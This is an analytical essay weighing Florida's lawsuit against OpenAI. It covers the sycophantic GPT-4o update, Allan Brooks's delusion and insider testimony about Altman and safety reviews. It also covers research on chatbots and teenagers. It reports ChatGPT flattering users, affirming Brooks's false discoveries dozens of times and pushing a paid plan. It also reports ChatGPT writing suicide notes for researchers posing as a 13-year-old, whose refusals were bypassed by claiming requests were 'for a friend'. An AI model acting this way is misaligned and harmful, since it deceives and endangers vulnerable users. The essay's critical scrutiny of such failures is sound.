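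OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote a week later.

The company began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This quick reversal is hard to reconcile with Florida's claim that OpenAI wanted agreement regardless of the consequences. But it followed a public embarrassment, and the complaints came from users who had noticed the flattery, while those who believed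 it had less reason to object.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce small updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done for HH.

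OpenAI also gave a partial excuse, writing that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. But Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at the company, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020, employees had argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends. Krueger tested the technology then and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

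### The version OpenAI went back to

The withdrawn update was available for less than a week, so it can explain very little of the harm in Florida's complaint. The version that replaced it, which employees called GG, is more important.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG |
| April | OpenAI extends the memory feature |
| 11 April | Adam Raine dies |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH |
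| 28–29 April | OpenAI withdraws HH and restores GG |
| 6–24 May | Allan Brooks develops and then abandons a delusion |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which replaces GPT-4o as the default |

In paragraph 169, Florida lists Raine and Brooks among GPT-4o's victims beside OpenAI's admission about disingenuous answers. That admission concerned HH, which had nothing to do with either case, since Raine died two weeks before HH came out and the conversation that harmed Brooks began a week after OpenAI withdrew it.

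Florida could have made a better argument from the same events. In its first account, OpenAI told users that they were back on a version "with more balanced behavior". But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was one of those updates, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. If that is right, OpenAI knowingly left a sycophantic model as the default for hundreds of millions of people because it was more capable in other ways. This would be much closer to the state's central charge than the release of HH, which OpenAI can describe as a mistake it corrected within days.

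In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the messages "got it on our radar". The company therefore had some warning before it released HH, and more by the time Brooks asked about pi.

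### Allan Brooks and his new mathematics

Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, had used ChatGPT for years for emails, recipes and advice. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked the chatbot about pi and began to speculate about mathematics. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil", Milton reported. When Brooks pointed out that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT mentioned Leonardo da Vinci.

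Over the following days ChatGPT helped Brooks develop a theory in which numbers change over time. It suggested applying the theory to the knapsack problem, a puzzle about fitting the most valuable set of items into a limited space, and then to cryptography. It told him he would need a paid plan for the cryptography work, and he bought one at once. It then told him they had broken the codes that protect banks and governments. On 15 May he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. Two days later ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street for vans.

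CP24's *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions, sues parent company OpenAI* (2025) reported that Brooks's records show he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of it was real. Each time, it reassured him. The exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, and Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). He wrote about 90,000 of those words, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*, so ChatGPT wrote roughly ten words for every one of his.

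Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks out of the delusion. When he first described his theory to it as a breakthrough, it replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. On 24 May he asked again neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini rated the chance that he had made such a discovery as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Florida's account omits Gemini. The first reply suggests that the tendency to match a user's excitement was not unique to OpenAI, and the second that a chatbot of the same period could answer sensibly when the question was not leading.

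Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later examined the transcript. Florida says in paragraph 112 that he found agreement in 86% of the exchanges and flattery in 91%. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, the figures come from a sample of 200 messages and cover only "unwavering agreement" and messages that affirmed how unusual the user was. Adler got them by running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over the messages. Without scores for ordinary conversations, it is hard to say how abnormal Brooks's scores were, though most people would see without a comparison that something had gone wrong.

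The origin of the classifiers may matter more than the percentages. OpenAI developed them with the MIT Media Lab and released them in March 2025, two months before Brooks's first question about pi, but had not committed to using them on ChatGPT. At the time, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Florida does not mention that OpenAI had a tool that could have flagged Brooks's exchange and, as far as anyone has reported, was not running it.

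The case is weaker evidence for the claims about memory and subscriptions. Canadian Lawyer reported that Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI himself, alleges that ChatGPT used stored memories to write follow-up questions that kept him engaged. Milton's account includes some of these questions, such as whether Brooks wanted to write a thesis. But Fortune describes the exchange as a single conversation, and a model can draw on earlier messages in the same conversation without a memory feature. ChatGPT also told Brooks to upgrade to the paid plan, which is the most direct support in the complaint for the claim about subscriptions, but one such message cannot show that OpenAI trained the model to sell them.

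Brooks's lawyers at Tech Justice Law trace his breakdown to the rushed launch of GPT-4o. That link is doubtful, because the breakdown came almost a year and several major updates after the launch. OpenAI's reply to Brooks's own complaint is more useful to him and to Florida, because a member of the company's support staff wrote that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement".

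Florida's only other example is Eugene Torres, an accountant whom ChatGPT told he could fly from a 19-storey building if he truly believed it. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Brooks was therefore not alone, but because the Times was looking for people in trouble, its count cannot show how common such crises are.

### Ten times as many "yes" as "no"

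As evidence about ordinary users, Florida cites a Washington Post analysis, stating in paragraph 104 that ChatGPT tells users "yes" around ten times as often as "no". De Vynck and Merrill's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* counted only replies that began with one of these words or a variation, such as "correct" or "wrong". Nearly 17,500 replies began with a form of "yes", almost ten times the number that began with a form of "no".

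Since there were 47,000 conversations, most replies must have opened with neither. The ratio is also little help in judging whether ChatGPT was right to agree. People often ask questions whose correct answer is yes, and a polite human expert might also say yes far more often than no. Measuring sycophancy would require checking how often ChatGPT agreed with false statements.

The sample has limits too. The Post downloaded 93,268 conversations from the Internet Archive, dating from June 2024 to August 2025, and kept those mainly in English. Users had created a public link to each one. People may be more likely to share strange or flattering conversations, and De Vynck and Merrill warned that the collection may not reflect overall use. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* noted that about 10% of the chats appeared to involve emotions, whereas OpenAI had put the figure at under 3% of messages.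 OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported that three-quarters of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing.

The individual chats are more persuasive than the ratio. One user asked about American car exports and received neutral statistics, but when the user hinted at a political opinion by asking about Ford's part in "the breakdown of America", ChatGPT denounced the company. Another mentioned a "global domination plan" involving Google's parent company and the film *Monsters, Inc.*, and ChatGPT called the film a disclosure of a "corporate New World Order". Both answers were sycophantic because they changed in response to a small cue from the user. De Vynck and Merrill wrote that this happened in "some chats". Florida quotes their phrase about a "personalized echo chamber" without that qualification and presents the echo chamber as the result of ChatGPT's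 general habit of saying yes.

### Growth targets and the end of GPT-4o

None of this settles why OpenAI made these choices. The best evidence on motive concerns its user figures. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the move was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when he oversaw the HH update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

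OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company wants to help users reach their goals, and looks at whether they return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. This defence is reasonable up to a point. Measuring return rates rather than time spent gives a company no direct reason to prolong a conversation. Long conversations also use more of OpenAI's computing power, and a subscriber on a flat fee pays no more for ten hours a day than for one. But a return rate cannot distinguish a person who comes back daily for recipes from one who, like Brooks, keeps coming back because of a delusion.

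Florida's specific theory that OpenAI wanted longer conversations to gain training data and subscriptions goes beyond this evidence. OpenAI does use some conversations to improve its models and does want more paying users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it increased usage and destabilised some users "inadvertently", then had to decide what to do about it.

OpenAI's main response was GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, said it still could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Wong replied that OpenAI had made its safeguards more reliable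 in long conversations. Researchers at MIT also found a large improvement, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Some users disliked the change and said they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality for it. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until February 2026.

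That same October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By then OpenAI knew what had happened with HH, and its own research with MIT had linked the heaviest use to the worst outcomes. The reporting includes no claim that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to reach the target. If it did, the memo and the decisions that followed would be stronger evidence for Florida than anything in the complaint about motive.

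## What insiders, memos and diaries say about priorities

Florida's evidence about the priorities of OpenAI's leaders comes mostly from people who worked with them, and it includes an email, a memo, a private diary and sworn testimony. Much of it is first-hand, and it is good evidence that several senior people distrusted Altman and that some thought safety research was losing out to products. But these insiders were mostly worried about future AI that people could not control, or about a board that could not rely on what its chief executive said. None of the insiders cited in this part of the complaint warned about children or users in distress.

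Most of the material comes from the New Yorker investigation of April 2026 or from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded the organisation and invested $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning a charitable mission to enrich insiders. At the jury trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, many of OpenAI's former leaders testified under oath.

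These two sources overlap. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that the New Yorker used memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and future Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei. Musk's lawyers also questioned Sutskever about his memo. An accusation that appears in both sources may therefore come from a single document.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Florida's source | Closeness to the events |
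|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Head of the Superalignment team | The New Yorker; his post on X | Direct knowledge of how OpenAI treated his team |
| William Saunders | Member of the same team | Press reports, July 2024 | Direct, but in general terms |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | The New Yorker | Direct knowledge of what Altman told her |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, board member | His deposition | Partly direct, but much came from Murati |
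| Helen Toner | Board member | A podcast, May 2024 | Direct knowledge of what Altman told the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Board member | Law360's report of her testimony | Direct for the board, less so for the staff |
| Greg Brockman | President | Press reports of his diary | His own words |

### The people who worked on safety

Leike led much of OpenAI's long-term safety research, so he was well placed to know how the company treated it. In an email to the board, he wrote that OpenAI had been "going off the rails on its mission". He said it ranked product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and safety and alignment (making AI do what people intend) third. Florida takes the email from The New Yorker and gives no date. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The email is stronger evidence than the post because he apparently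 wrote it while he still worked at OpenAI and had no resignation to justify.

The complaint's most specific claim about resources is that the Superalignment team got a 1–2% share of computing power instead of the promised 20%. AI researchers need computing power for nearly all their experiments. An unnamed researcher on the team told The New Yorker that most of what it got was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money.

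Florida says Altman made this promise in 2022, but OpenAI announced the team in 2023. He may have made a private pledge earlier, though the complaint does not describe one. The two percentages may also refer to different totals. OpenAI's computing power was growing quickly, so 20% of what it had when it made the promise would have been a much smaller share of its total a year later. The company's usage records could settle this. The 1–2% figure is plausible and fits Leike's email, but no named witness has confirmed it.

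OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in 2024 and later its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI more capable than people. Florida cites no source for the second closure, although it could have cited Rosie Campbell, a former member of that team, who testified in the Musk trial on 7 May 2026, less than four weeks before Florida sued. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had seen OpenAI become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. When she learned at the end of 2024 that her team was closing, she could have applied for other jobs at the company, but she found none that would let her continue the work.

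Under cross-examination, Campbell responded to OpenAI's usual argument for commercial growth, that advanced AI needs enormous computing power and somebody has to pay for it. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her sworn, first-hand testimony supports Leike on the company's general direction, but it does not show that OpenAI released an unsafe product.

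Florida's other evidence from safety staff is vaguer. Saunders said that OpenAI prioritised "getting out newer, shinier products" and made decisions "in service of meeting the shipping date". Florida puts these remarks directly after its account of the GPT-4o launch and calls them the "standard point of view for OpenAI executives". But neither remark mentions GPT-4o. Saunders was also a researcher on one team, and what he saw there doesn't establish what executives in general believed.

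The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is even weaker evidence about ChatGPT. Florida says the letter corroborates OpenAI's carelessness, but the sentence it quotes is an informed opinion about AI companies in general, which "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and doesn't describe anything OpenAI did. Florida also credits "insiders" with a remark about Altman's "singular obsession" with reaching AGI first. The remark appears to come from an article in The Times about Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI.

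Florida could also have used a declaration from the Musk case by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic. It was filed in April 2025 with a brief by 12 former employees supporting Musk's claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about his part in making departing staff sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company. If former staff thought they could not speak freely, there may have been more warnings than the public knows about.

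### Two disputes over safety reviews

Two episodes are more relevant to Florida's case than the arguments over research teams, because they concern reviews that OpenAI was supposed to complete before releasing a product.

The complaint alleges that Altman told the board at a December 2022 meeting that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that when directors asked for proof, they learned the panel had not approved some of them. He also allegedly failed to mention that another product had been released without a required review. Florida cites no source for these allegations. In her podcast interview, Toner similarly accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". She was at the board's meetings, so her account is first-hand, but she gave no dates or details.

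GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three months after the meeting, so the panel still had time to review the remaining features. Florida therefore describes a false statement to the board, not necessarily an unsafe release. The product released without its review would be more important, but Florida does not name it in the complaint or explain what happened to its users.

The second dispute, in 2023, has much better support. According to the complaint, Altman told "the OpenAI president" that, on legal advice, a new model did not need a safety review. Someone then asked the general counsel, who replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." Florida misidentifies the executive, who was Murati, the chief technology officer. OpenAI's president was Brockman. According to Futurism, Murati testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the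 internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered, "no."

A named witness has sworn to what Altman told her directly, and a written message from the lawyer supports her account. Few allegations in the complaint are as well supported, but Florida cites only The New Yorker for this one.

It is still unclear whether Altman's statement affected users. Sutskever, who included the episode in his memo, testified that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. If Murati checked with the lawyer and then sent the model for review, users would have been no worse off. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify about nonprofits, said no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But the lawyers had asked him to assume that Altman released the model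 without a review, so his opinion is not evidence that this happened.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's 52-page memo about Altman went to three independent directors in 2023. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. He confirmed writing this in a deposition on 1 October 2025 and again at the trial. Florida cites the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a user posted on the forum LessWrong.

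The transcript shows that much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, or checked several other stories with the people involved. His claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Asked about the Turbo episode, he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". However, he also said he had learned no facts that changed his view.

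Florida makes its own allegations about Y Combinator and about Loopt, Altman's first company, where employees twice tried to remove him. These allegations may affect how much a jury trusts him, but they concern events before ChatGPT existed.

According to the complaint, Sutskever's memos said Altman deceived people about "internal safety protocols". The Turbo episode fits that description. But many of the other episodes lawyers asked Sutskever about were disputes among managers, such as who would run research and how Altman had responded to criticism from Murati. The memos are therefore better evidence that Altman misled his colleagues than that he endangered the public.

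Sutskever also contradicted Florida's claim that he left because of the rushed GPT-4o review. Under oath, he said he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company. He had some reason to be tactful, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But his financial interest also makes his criticism of Altman more credible, because damaging the company could cost him money.

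### Why the board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Florida quotes the board as finding that he was "not candid" with directors, but the board's phrase was "not consistently candid". Omitting "consistently" makes the accusation sound broader than it was.

The complaint changes Toner's account in a similar way. She said that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. Florida quotes these words and then adds, outside the quotation marks, that the lies were "about critical safety risks", which Toner's sentence does not say. She then gave several examples, and only the one about safety processes fits Florida's description. Others concerned Altman's ownership of an investment fund and his alleged lies to directors when he was trying to remove her.

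As one of her examples, Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Florida does not use this example here, although ChatGPT is at the centre of its lawsuit. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on the main point.

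Altman replied that OpenAI had expected little from the launch and had talked with the board about a release plan. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for about eight months. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post that goes through her claims one by one, accepts that the board was not told in advance but finds no sign that Altman broke a rule. This is a fair answer to the charge of misconduct, but it is less reassuring about oversight, since a board responsible for safety can hardly question a launch it has not heard about.

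McCauley, who became a director in 2018, testified by video that Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that the directors doubted what he told them. Florida's quotations about a "toxic culture of lying" come from a news report, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). McCauley saw Altman's dealings with the board firsthand, but her claim that other people at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty was based partly on what the board had heard.

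The dismissal lasted four days. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered him a job, and Sutskever signed a letter asking for his return. Altman returned as chief executive on 21 November, with a largely new board. This support does not show that his colleagues thought him honest. Sutskever said he had feared for the company's survival. Murati testified that Altman had sometimes deceived her and others, but that she had wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

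### What the 2024 review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the results in March 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. They also found that the old board was entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it.

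Florida discusses the review in paragraph 155 but leaves out this finding, which is one of OpenAI's best answers to this part of the case. The complaint repeats The New Yorker's reporting that people close to the inquiry thought its design limited transparency and that the lawyers never wrote a report. If there is no written report, outsiders have only a summary from OpenAI, which had just decided to keep its chief executive.

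The finding is probably right about the directors' main reason, because Toner gave much the same explanation. Fortune (2024) reported that she blamed Altman's dishonesty and denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that at the trial she also cited his resistance to oversight. But OpenAI cannot use the finding to dismiss the safety issue entirely, because some of the statements that led the board to distrust Altman were about safety reviews.

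### Brockman's diary and the pursuit of investment

Florida's most vivid evidence of motive is Brockman's private diary, which he had to read from at the Musk trial. In 2017 he asked, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that "making the money for us sounds great" and that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. The complaint attributes some of these lines to "executives at OpenAI", but Brockman wrote them all, and he is not a defendant in Florida's case.

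A private diary is often more candid than a public statement, and these entries show that Brockman wanted to become very rich. He does not mention safety in them, and he wrote them five years before ChatGPT came out. He was also not the only founder thinking about a commercial future. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla.

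Page Hedley, a former ethics adviser, gave The New Yorker a more worrying account of Brockman. When Hedley proposed ways to avoid an international arms race over AI, Brockman reportedly asked how they would help OpenAI raise money, and suggested playing world powers against each other. The account is first-hand if Hedley was in the conversation, and it is about priorities rather than personal wealth. But it concerns geopolitics, which has little to do with chatbot design.

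The company's structure gives a better picture of the financial pressure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The complaint describes three later steps:

- In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. An investor with $10 million at stake could therefore make as much as $1 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion in total soon afterwards.
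- In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning this company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business that must also consider a public purpose, and removing the cap on profits.
- SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, then agreed to invest $40 billion, half of it on condition that OpenAI lifted the cap by early 2026. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025.

SoftBank's condition put $20 billion at risk if OpenAI did not restructure in time. That gave OpenAI a strong incentive to change its legal form, which is different from cutting back on safety tests. The condition also came too late to explain the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before OpenAI proposed the restructuring. It fits better with the 2025 decisions about engagement, though Florida does not make that connection in these paragraphs and gives no source for the SoftBank figures.

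The complaint is inconsistent about the nonprofit. In paragraph 35 Florida says the restructuring plan would end the nonprofit's oversight, but in paragraph 23 it alleges that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, governs the organisation and oversees its subsidiaries. Florida needs the second claim to keep the Foundation in the case. Schizer's criticism at the Musk trial was more careful. He said the nonprofit had given up valuable rights in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether lack of money had prevented it from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

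Florida also alleges that Altman gave up a safety commitment to get Microsoft's money. Amodei had asked for a clause that would have obliged OpenAI to help any project that reached AGI first, even a competitor's. According to the complaint, Altman agreed, but the clause disappeared just before the deal closed and Altman then denied it had existed. Drafts of the contract could prove this. Amodei was close to the negotiations, but he now runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in how people see OpenAI.

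### Altman's testimony and the end of the Musk trial

Altman has rejected the accusations of dishonesty since they became public. In May 2024 he said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. At the trial two years later he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." In response to the claim that he had betrayed the nonprofit, he said OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity" through hard work.

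Other witnesses defended the company's record on safety. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reported that several of them disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its commitments to pursue profit. One of them, OpenAI's "chief futurist", said Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety. OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was an attempt to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded. Florida has no such commercial interest, but some of the witnesses it relies on do, including Murati and Sutskever, who have each started AI companies.

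On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, which concerned the deadline and not Altman's conduct, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The case ended before the jury could consider the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained. Musk said he would appeal.

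OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on whether the former directors and executives had told the truth. Florida sued two weeks later and used the trial testimony in several places in its complaint, but did not mention the verdict in the paragraphs on Altman.

### Which dangers the insiders had in mind

The insiders' warnings were serious, but few were about the kind of harm Florida describes. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to deal with a problem that, in words the complaint quotes, could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Campbell's team worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI. Sutskever reportedly told staff that within a few years almost everyone at the company would have to work on safety, which was also a warning about future systems. If OpenAI had given Leike all the computing power it promised, his team would have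 used it mainly on these problems.

A chatbot that flatters people instead of telling them the truth is poorly aligned, so better research on controlling advanced AI might have helped with that too. Florida can also argue that a company willing to neglect its most prominent safety project was probably neglecting others. This is a reasonable inference about culture, but it needs evidence that OpenAI neglected safety work that affected ChatGPT's users. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo comes closest to such evidence because it involved a safety check on a commercial model, but nobody has shown that the model skipped the review or that the review would have covered vulnerable users.

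Florida does not cite the most relevant insider, Gretchen Krueger, the former policy researcher who said that OpenAI had foreseen some of the harm to users. She neither sat on the board nor led a famous team, but her warning was about the danger at issue here. The witnesses in the Musk trial might know of similar warnings. Musk's lawyers had little reason to ask them about teenagers or people in distress, but Florida's lawyers could.

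## Research warnings about children and vulnerable users

OpenAI's insiders mostly worried about future AI, but outside researchers have studied the harms Florida is suing over. In paragraphs 69–86 and 115–124 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites more than a dozen studies, surveys and expert opinions about teenagers, loneliness, dependence and weakened thinking. Some of this research is good, but almost all of it came out after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, some of it concerns other companies' products, and Florida misstates several results. OpenAI's own publications, including one from 2023, are better evidence of what the company knew.

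### The trial OpenAI helped to run

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

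Florida correctly reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This is only an association, because the participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so the result doesn't just reflect already lonely people using ChatGPT more. But a breakup during the study, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

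Florida leaves out that average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT helped, since the trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain the change. People also socialised slightly less on average, but that is hard to attribute to ChatGPT for the same reasons.

The complaint says the trial "corroborates" research on teenagers, but the participants' average age was about 40, and the older ones were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent. Their use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and 28 minutes for the heaviest user. Allan Brooks, by contrast, spent 300 hours on his delusion in less than three weeks. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about the kind of use that produced the worst cases.

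The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful to Florida. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned the ordinary text version were slightly lonelier and more dependent at the end of the study than people assigned either voice version. This suggests that design choices can affect dependence, as Florida argues. But Fang and colleagues did not vary sycophancy or memory, the two features Florida blames most.

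### Researchers posing as teenagers

In paragraph 77, Florida says that chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month "90% of the time", and gives figures of 30% or 40% for three other bad ideas. The numbers come from Clark (2025), *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, and are shares of the ten chatbots he tested, not of repeated conversations. Nine supported the month in the bedroom, four supported dropping out of school, and three supported dating an older teacher.

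Clark, a psychiatrist, played three troubled teenagers, who each sought support for two harmful ideas. The conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and he pressed each chatbot to take a clear position. He reports that the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, although his tables add up to 20. ChatGPT endorsed one of its six, probably the proposal to spend a month in the bedroom, and no chatbot did better. A companion app called Nomi AI endorsed five. Florida mentions that Clark tested ChatGPT but omits its score.

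The remaining figure in the complaint concerns a girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", which Clark meant as a euphemism for suicide. Three of the ten chatbots supported the idea, though Clark wrote that they may not have understood it. All ten responded firmly when a teenager talked openly about self-harm. The study is small, and Clark chose the chatbots himself, but it points to a weakness in recognising indirect signs of danger.

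*Fake Friend* (2025), from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is much worse for OpenAI because it tested only ChatGPT. Researchers opened three free accounts posing as 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on her weight, and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. In each conversation, they used 20 prepared prompts and followed up on ChatGPT's suggestions. Within two minutes, ChatGPT was advising the depressed girl on how to hurt herself more "safely", and after 72 minutes it had written suicide notes for her. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could get around the refusal by saying it was for a friend or a presentation.

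The group then sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through the API, the interface for software developers. It judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful, or 53%. Of those, 297 also suggested how to continue the conversation. Florida does not use the last finding in these paragraphs, although it would support the claim that ChatGPT is designed to prolong conversations.

The 53% figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Most were plainly risky, but a few were ordinary health questions, such as whether picking at skin delays healing. Most also gave no age, so the model often had little indication that the user was a child. The researchers themselves judged which answers were harmful, and a second person checked their judgments. But testing through the API may have made ChatGPT look safer than it was. Through the API, ChatGPT gave at least one harmful answer to 36 of the 60 prompts,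 compared with 45 in ordinary conversations, where the researchers could also argue with a refusal.

Florida writes that "a typical conversation with ChatGPT" consisted of a brief warning followed by a detailed plan for drug use, dieting or self-injury. Associated Press reporters who reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges described them similarly, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. But these conversations were typical only of a test designed to draw out bad answers. They are good evidence that a determined 13-year-old could get dangerous advice from ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, but they don't measure how often that happened.

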